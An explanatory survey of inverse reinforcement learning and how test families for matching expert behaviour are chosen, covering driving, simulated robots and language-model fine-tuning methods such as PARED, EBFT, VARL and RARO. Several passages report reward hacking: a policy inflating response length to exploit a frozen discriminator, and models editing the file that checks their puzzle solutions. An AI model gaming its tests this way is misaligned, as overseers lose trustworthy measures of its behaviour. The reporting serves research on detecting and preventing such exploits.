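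The formulas also show a limitation of the centroid. It rewards repeating the expert's actions, whatever those actions achieve. Suppose an expert always stays in state 1, and then someone swaps the effects of the two buttons. Lazzati and Metelli's estimator gives a reward of 1 for pressing "stay" in state 1, 0 for "switch" there, and 1/2 for either action in the unvisited state 2. The best policy for this reward keeps pressing "stay", which now moves it back and forth between the states. If the expert wanted to be in state 1, this policy scores 4/3 out of a possible 2. Lazzati and Metelli found similar behaviour in grids where they reversed the direction buttons, with learned policies that closely resembled ones designed to replay the expert's actions.

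### Planning for the worst candidate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject averaging for Lavaland because it ignores the uncertainty they measured. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 points but crosses an unknown terrain that is worth either −10 or +10, with equal probability. The terrain's mean value is zero, so an agent that averages takes the shortcut, as if it knew the terrain was harmless. An agent that maximises its worst-case score takes the detour, because the detour scores 0 and the shortcut could score −8.

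The worst case depends on what the agent compares each score with. The scores above treat the detour as zero under every candidate. If we instead set the shortcut to zero, the detour scores either 8 or −12, so the agent prefers the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out this problem and compare several reference points. In their preliminary tests, the average feature scores from the training environment worked best. Using them makes the agent fall back on familiar behaviour.

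Another option, which needs no reference point, is to minimise the largest loss relative to the best policy for each candidate reward. The shortcut loses 8 if the terrain is bad and the detour loses 12 if it is good, so this criterion selects the shortcut. It protects the agent equally against driving into lava and missing a pot of gold. Lazzati and Metelli note that the criterion is generally hard to compute, that it can be too conservative, and that the policy it selects depends on how the designer bounds the set of rewards.

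Worst-case planning relative to familiar behaviour makes sense when mistakes are irreversible and familiar behaviour is safe. But the agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, and it may be more cautious than any single candidate reward requires. In their main experiments, the robot assumes the worst candidate separately at each step, even if no single candidate is that bad at every step. They chose this version because it was more robust when the robot had only a limited sample of candidates.

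The case for averaging is stronger when the agent can ask questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume an agent that maximises expected reward while still learning which reward is right. A household robot shouldn't have to find out how its owner wants the walls painted before it bakes a cake, but it should avoid actions that would stop it following the owner's wishes later. They therefore penalise an action by how much it reduces the scores the agent could still achieve on the possible rewards. The penalty applies when the agent chooses an action, not when it plans, so the agent can start an ambitious plan and stop to ask before an irreversible step.

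In the flight example, the two-dollar flight loses 29 points under one reward and 5 under the other. If one of the two rewards is right and both are equally likely, the assistant loses 17 points on average by booking without asking. It should therefore ask Alice first, unless asking would lose more than 17 points.

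## How are test families chosen in practice, and what have experiments found?

A designer rarely knows in advance which tests will cover the true reward, so the choice often depends on what they can measure and how much training they can run. The table compares five common approaches.

| Approach | What it can detect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen features | Differences in the average of anything on the designer's list | Knowledge of the task, and blindness to anything left off the list |
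| Kernel | With a characteristic kernel, any difference in the distribution of the inputs it compares | A choice of scale, and a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the sample size |
| Learned discriminator | Any difference that the network can represent and that training finds | Repeated retraining, instability, and a risk of relying on irrelevant cues |
| Successor features | The same differences as the features they add up | A network that predicts future feature totals, plus a source of features |
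| Scenario tests | Failures in listed situations, including failures within a single run | A simulator, and someone to write each test |

### Highway driving and simulated robots

Abbeel and Ng tested their loop in 2004 in a simulator of a three-lane highway. The learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than the other traffic, and could steer into any lane or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. The demonstrator drove for two minutes, or 1,200 steps, in each of five styles. In one style, the demonstrator avoided collisions and preferred the right-hand lane. In another, the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible, and in a third, stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. After 30 rounds of the loop, Abbeel and Ng inspected the learned policies and selected one for each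 style. The selected policies drove recognisably like the demonstrator.

Matching 15 numbers was enough to copy a way of driving, good or bad. However, the numerical comparison used the same features as training, so only the visual check could have revealed a difference in how often the car changed lanes.

In 2016, Ho and Ermon replaced the list of features with a neural-network discriminator. They tested this on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. For each task, they trained an expert on the true cost and gave the learners only recordings of about 50 steps each. They then scored the learners on the true cost, which the learners had not been trained on.

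On most of the simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few recordings. On the humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Learners that used Abbeel and Ng's or Syed and Schapire's linear reward classes did well on the simplest tasks, but on a four-legged robot they did worse than random actions. Behavioural cloning beat GAIL on one task, where a simple arm reaches for a target.

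### Successor features remove the adversary

A learned discriminator makes training harder because the reward keeps changing as the policy learns. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, avoid this by calculating the worst test directly. In Abbeel and Ng's family of weighted feature sums, the test with the largest gap has weights proportional to

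J_φ(π_E) − J_φ(π),

the expert's feature scores minus the learner's. In the two-state example, with "one-way" as the expert and "always stay" as the learner, the difference is (−2/3, 2/3). It points in the same direction as the weights in the first round of Abbeel and Ng's loop.

The learner also needs to predict how each action affects future features. It uses a network to predict successor features, which are the discounted totals of each feature after a given action in a given state. Multiplying each total by its current weight and adding the results gives the action's value under the current test, so the learner doesn't have to train a new value function each time the weights change.

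The features come from a second network that trains at the same time. Jain and colleagues tried six kinds of feature, and those from a network trained to predict the next state worked best. They expect such features to be rich enough to cover the expert's reward, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees this.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated robot tasks, giving it one demonstration per task and no record of the expert's actions. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, its average score was 16% higher than its competitors'. The competitors included behavioural cloning and another non-adversarial method, both of which saw the expert's actions. When they switched to a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, their method did almost as well as before, while the adversarial methods got considerably worse. The method's features depend only on the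 state, so it can learn from video, but it also has the limits of state-only tests described earlier.

### Scenario tests in place of demonstrations

Car makers already write pass/fail tests for automated driving, and engineers usually adjust the planner's cost function by hand until the car passes. Fischer, Werling and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and BMW automate this adjustment in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*.

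Each test consists of a traffic scenario and a number f computed from the car's path, and the car passes if f is at least zero. For a limit on acceleration, f is the limit minus the highest acceleration during the run, so a gentle start can't make up for one violent stop. Most of the earlier criteria use expected scores, but f is computed from a single run.

The method searches for cost parameters as follows:

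1. Propose new parameters close to the current ones.
2. Run the planner through every scenario and calculate f for each test.
3. Add up log σ(f) over the tests, where σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), giving each test a weight.
4. Accept the new parameters if the total improves, and sometimes even if it doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Increase the weights of the failing tests and repeat until every test passes.

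The logarithm in step 3 is strongly negative for a clear failure and close to zero for a comfortable pass. This limits how much passing one test by a wide margin can compensate for failing another.

In a simulated car-following task, Fischer and colleagues first wrote two tests by hand. One required the car to restore a safe distance within four seconds, and the other to finish close to its target speed. Parameters fitted to these two tests also improved the car's behaviour in a third scenario, where it reached a safe distance after three seconds instead of five.

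The tests for the larger evaluation were generated from expert runs. To pass, the car had to finish no more than 1 metre closer to the car in front than the expert did, and no more than 0.5 metres per second slower than the expert. The initial parameters passed 47.5% of the training tests and 55% of the tests from 20 new scenarios. The fitted parameters passed every test in both sets. On recordings of real traffic, parameters fitted to only six tests passed 24 of 30 tests from new scenarios.

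These results show that a few tests can be enough to tune a planner with four to six parameters. They are weaker evidence that tests can replace demonstrations, because the tests in the larger evaluation came from demonstrations.

The fitted parameters also show that a planner can pass the tests without recovering the underlying cost function. The expert runs came from a cost function with known weights, so we can compare the fitted weights with the expert's. Relative to the weight on reaching the target speed, the fitted penalty on jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) is about 40 times the expert's. The planner still passed every test because the tests checked only the final distance and speed. An engineer who cares about comfort would have to add a test for it.

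### PARED: eight features for judging a chatbot

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action can be the whole response. Each run then has one step, and a policy's score on a test is the average reward its responses receive. Such a model usually learns from demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is behavioural cloning applied to text. SFT trains the model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of the demonstrated responses.

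Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ask whether the same demonstrations can also provide a reward that people can inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, which another language model assigns on a scale from 1 to 10
- five topic proportions, from a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together
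- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

A discriminator then estimates the probability that a response with features z is a demonstration:

D(z) = σ(w·P₂(z) + b).

P₂(z) contains the eight features, their eight squares and their 28 pairwise products. The weights w and the constant b are fitted to the data. The policy's reward is log D(z), with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started from.

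This gives 44 tests, of which only 35 are independent because the five topic proportions always add up to 1. Wiliński and colleagues show that the best-fitting discriminator does no better than chance exactly when the policy and the demonstrations have the same average on all 44 tests. PARED's family is therefore quadratic, like the family in the control examples, but applied to features of a response.

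The discriminator has to change during training because the policy does. After a short warm-up, PARED refits it with each new batch of responses. Each fit gives half the weight to the original data and half to responses from the last 30 steps and their matching demonstrations, with newer responses counting more. The features stay fixed and only the coefficients change.

### Win rates after fine-tuning

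The main experiment trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer the same prompts differently for adults and children. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, following separate instructions for each audience. The two audiences had separate discriminators but shared one policy.

The experiment compared PARED with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the demonstrations to its own saved responses, and with "direct reward", which maximises the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original in 800 comparisons, excluding ties.

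| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did best when it started from the SFT model, but without SFT it did worse than SFT alone. Direct reward made the SFT model worse, which suggests that, for this model, learning how the demonstrations combine the features worked better than maximizing two of them.

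The result didn't hold for a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where direct reward reached 75.9% after SFT and PARED reached 61.8%. On a different set of prompts and demonstrations, PARED improved Qwen more when starting from the original model (71.7%) than from the SFT model (66.6%).

The lead over DPO is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (83.0% to 88.2% for PARED and 78.9% to 84.7% for DPO). The intervals account only for the limited number of comparisons, not for variation between training runs or errors by the judge, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed. This reduces bias towards the first or second response, but not a preference for a certain style or length. Language models also wrote the demonstrations and scored two of the features, so the experiment doesn't show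 that people would prefer the trained model.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

A learned reward can also select responses without any further training. Wiliński and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, and compared the highest-reward response with one chosen at random from the rest. The highest-reward response won 58.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

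This is a modest gain, given how well the discriminator separated the demonstrations from the model's responses. It scored a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. This probability is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50%.

Selection is harder because all 16 candidates come from the same model, and Wiliński and colleagues found that they varied little. They also found that the AUC fell from 87.5% when the two sets of responses came from different models to 68% when GPT-5.1 wrote both, with and without the instructions for the audience. Much of what the discriminator detects may therefore be which model wrote the response, and that doesn't help it choose between candidates from one model.

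### How a frozen discriminator rewarded length

Wiliński and colleagues tested what refitting contributes by freezing the discriminator after its first fit and training the SFT model against it. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532.

This happened because the policy could earn more reward by writing longer responses. For adults, the discriminator's coefficients were 2.57 for length and 2.75 for squared length. If a response scores 8 out of 10 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, growing from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the discriminator's odds that it is a demonstration by about 14.5. This calculation includes the interactions between length and these scores but ignores those between length and topics.

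By the end, the frozen discriminator's AUC had fallen to about 8%, meaning it nearly always scored the policy's responses above the demonstrations. The policy had maximised the test instead of matching the expert on it. With refitting, response length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 54%, because refitting could change the discriminator's coefficients once responses became too long.

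Refitting also raised the win rate against the original model from 58.1% to 85.8%. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the win rate was 84.6% with refitting and 83.7% without, so refitting mattered most when the family contained a feature that the policy could easily exploit. The model that started without SFT showed no such growth in length, so freezing a discriminator doesn't always cause this failure.

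### Wider families for language models

Other recent methods use tests that nobody has to name in advance. The table compares them with PARED.

| Method | Tests | How it compares responses | Other training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARED | 44 combinations of eight named features | Pooled over all prompts for an audience | None from a verifier |
| EBFT | Weighted sums of a frozen model's activations | Separately for each prompt | Optional next-token prediction |
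| VARL | A discriminator that retrains on a chosen view of the output | Given the prompt | An automatic check of correctness |
| RARO | A language model that reasons about which answer is the expert's | In pairs, for each question | None from a verifier |

In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) describe energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), which uses a frozen copy of the model to turn each prompt and response into a long list of internal activations. For each prompt, EBFT minimises the squared distance between the average activations of the model's responses and the demonstration's activations. This is Abbeel and Ng's distance with activations as features, applied to one prompt at a time.

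With n sampled responses, the reward for response j is

2φⱼ·φ_E − (2/(n−1)) Σ φⱼ·φᵢ, summed over the other responses i,

where φ_E lists the demonstration's activations. The first term rewards similarity to the demonstration and the second penalises similarity to the model's other responses, so repeating one good answer loses reward. No discriminator is needed.

After EBFT, the model's first-choice answers to programming questions were correct 54.8% of the time, compared with 48.3% after SFT and 53.5% after reinforcement learning on whether the code passed its tests. EBFT also predicted the text of unseen solutions better than SFT, even in a version that trained only on the activations. Text prediction wasn't part of the test family, so this is some evidence that training on the activations improves more than the activations themselves. Reinforcement learning on correctness made the model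 much worse at predicting the solutions than it was originally.

EBFT performed much worse without the feature-scaling step that stops correlated activations from dominating the distance. Random weights in the frozen network did only slightly worse than trained ones, and a larger network brought no clear benefit. Jelassi and colleagues have tested the method only on models with up to 7 billion parameters and with short samples during training.

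**VARL.** Many tasks have an automatic check, or verifier, that covers only part of what people want. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the verifier's result by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the output. A wrong answer gets no reward even if it looks human-written, and a correct answer gets more reward if it resembles the demonstrations.

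In the bug-fixing experiment, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and its edits stayed about as small as human ones. A model trained only on the verifier was similarly accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program.

In another experiment, the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that checked its solutions. Models trained on the verifier after SFT cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. With VARL, the model cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating appeared early in VARL training, but Damani and colleagues think it then declined because the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model, without anyone having to write a test for edited files. However, 10% of the demonstrations also included cheating, so a policy that matched them exactly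 would have cheated 10% of the time.

RARO trains one language model both to answer questions and to act as a critic that tries to pick out the expert's answer from a pair (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, *Escaping the Verifier*, 2025). The paper explains that a critic shown one answer at a time can only guess once the policy becomes as good as the expert, and that its random verdicts then destabilise training. RARO's critic sees both answers, so it can declare a tie instead.

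On a number puzzle, RARO solved 54.4% of problems, compared with 40.7% for SFT and 57.7% for training with a verifier. On harder mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best other method without a verifier and 66.2% for training with a verifier. Its poems beat the expert's in 25% of comparisons, up from 5.9% after SFT, but a language model was again the judge.

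RARO's critic can use any feature of the answers, but its adversarial training is sensitive to design choices. On mathematics with the smallest model, the full method reached 41.3% accuracy. In changes each tested separately, accuracy fell to 38.6% when the critic could not declare a tie, 36.9% when it judged answers singly instead of in pairs, and 35.4% when it was not also trained on a store of earlier answers. Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable reward to future work.

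### Is a small named family easier to inspect?

The length experiment supports this claim. Anyone who looked at the coefficients could see that longer responses would get a higher reward, and could remove the feature or refit the discriminator. The same weakness occurs in families that are harder to interpret. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. They solved this by giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

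But of PARED's eight features, only length is fully transparent. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from a large language model whose reasoning is hidden, and the meanings of the topics can change between training runs. The 36 squares and products of these features also make single coefficients hard to interpret. In the frozen discriminator for children, for example, length has a positive coefficient, but its product with helpfulness has a coefficient of −4.52.

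A more serious objection is that a policy can pass every test and still change in ways the family doesn't measure. PARED allows this in at least three ways.

First, the features may not measure the behaviour that changed. For instance, none of the eight directly measures whether a response invents a source. The helpfulness score may fall if the scoring model detects the invention, but otherwise inventing a source doesn't lower the policy's reward.

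Second, the discriminator uses only the averages of the features, their squares and their products. Suppose half of the expert's responses get a harmlessness score of 7 and half get 9, while of every 30 responses from the policy, 24 get 8, five get 9 and one gets 3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 8 and a mean square of 65. If harmlessness is unrelated to the other features for both the expert and the policy, and those other features match, the policy passes all 44 tests even though one in 30 of its responses is much more harmful than any of the expert's.

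Third, the discriminator pools all the prompts for an audience. A policy that gives long answers to simple questions and short answers to difficult ones can still have the right overall distribution of lengths. The length tests can't detect this problem, though the helpfulness score may. EBFT compares responses separately for each prompt, so it is less likely to miss it.

PARED's measurements suggest such changes can happen. In the successful run that started from the SFT model, the discriminator's AUC stayed close to chance, rising from 52% to 54%. A Gaussian-kernel distance on the same eight features, which can detect differences that quadratic tests miss, roughly tripled from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The kernel's scale changed slightly between measurements, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but a separate measure of the gap in length also grew. The responses the judge liked best had therefore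 moved away from the demonstrations. They may be a real improvement on the SFT model's responses, but they aren't evidence that closer matching produced the higher win rate.

A short list of features shows what the designer chose to measure, so a reviewer can see that no feature covers truthfulness. A reviewer can't easily tell whether truthfulness affects a learned discriminator's score, but the discriminator may detect a problem that no designer listed, as VARL's did with the edited files.

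### What held-out tests would show

Most of these experiments check the trained policy on new prompts or scenarios. This shows whether it still passes the same kinds of test in new situations. To find out whether it has changed in ways the family doesn't measure, the designer has to hold back some of the tests as well:

1. Write a broad list of tests before training, and set some aside at random.
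2. Train on the rest.
3. Measure the gap between the policy and the expert on the withheld tests, before and after training.

If the withheld gaps shrink along with the trained ones, training on the family has also brought the policy closer to the expert in behaviour the family doesn't test. If they stay the same, the policy has improved only on the trained tests. If they grow while the trained gaps shrink, the policy is improving on the trained tests at the expense of other behaviour.

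Damani and colleagues come closest to this. After training models on stories, they had a language model label 200 stories from each model on 15 features they hadn't tuned, such as genre, pacing and amount of dialogue. More than half of the stories from the model trained only to win comparisons had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human distribution. But the 15 features weren't fully independent of the training, because the summaries that VARL's discriminator read also described style and tone.

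PARED's seven-feature version did not use length in training, so comparing its response lengths with those of the demonstrations would be another held-out test.

Detecting rare failures takes many prompts. A policy that fails once in 1,000 responses has a 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67 probability of showing no failures on 400 prompts. Testing many features, however, raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 withheld tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, we should expect one alarm even if nothing has changed.

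A withheld test also stops being independent once the designer uses it to choose between models. In one experiment with 500 demonstrations, Wiliński and colleagues selected versions of the seven-feature policy using the same judgements they then reported. They warn that the resulting win rates, which reached 70.7%, may be too optimistic.
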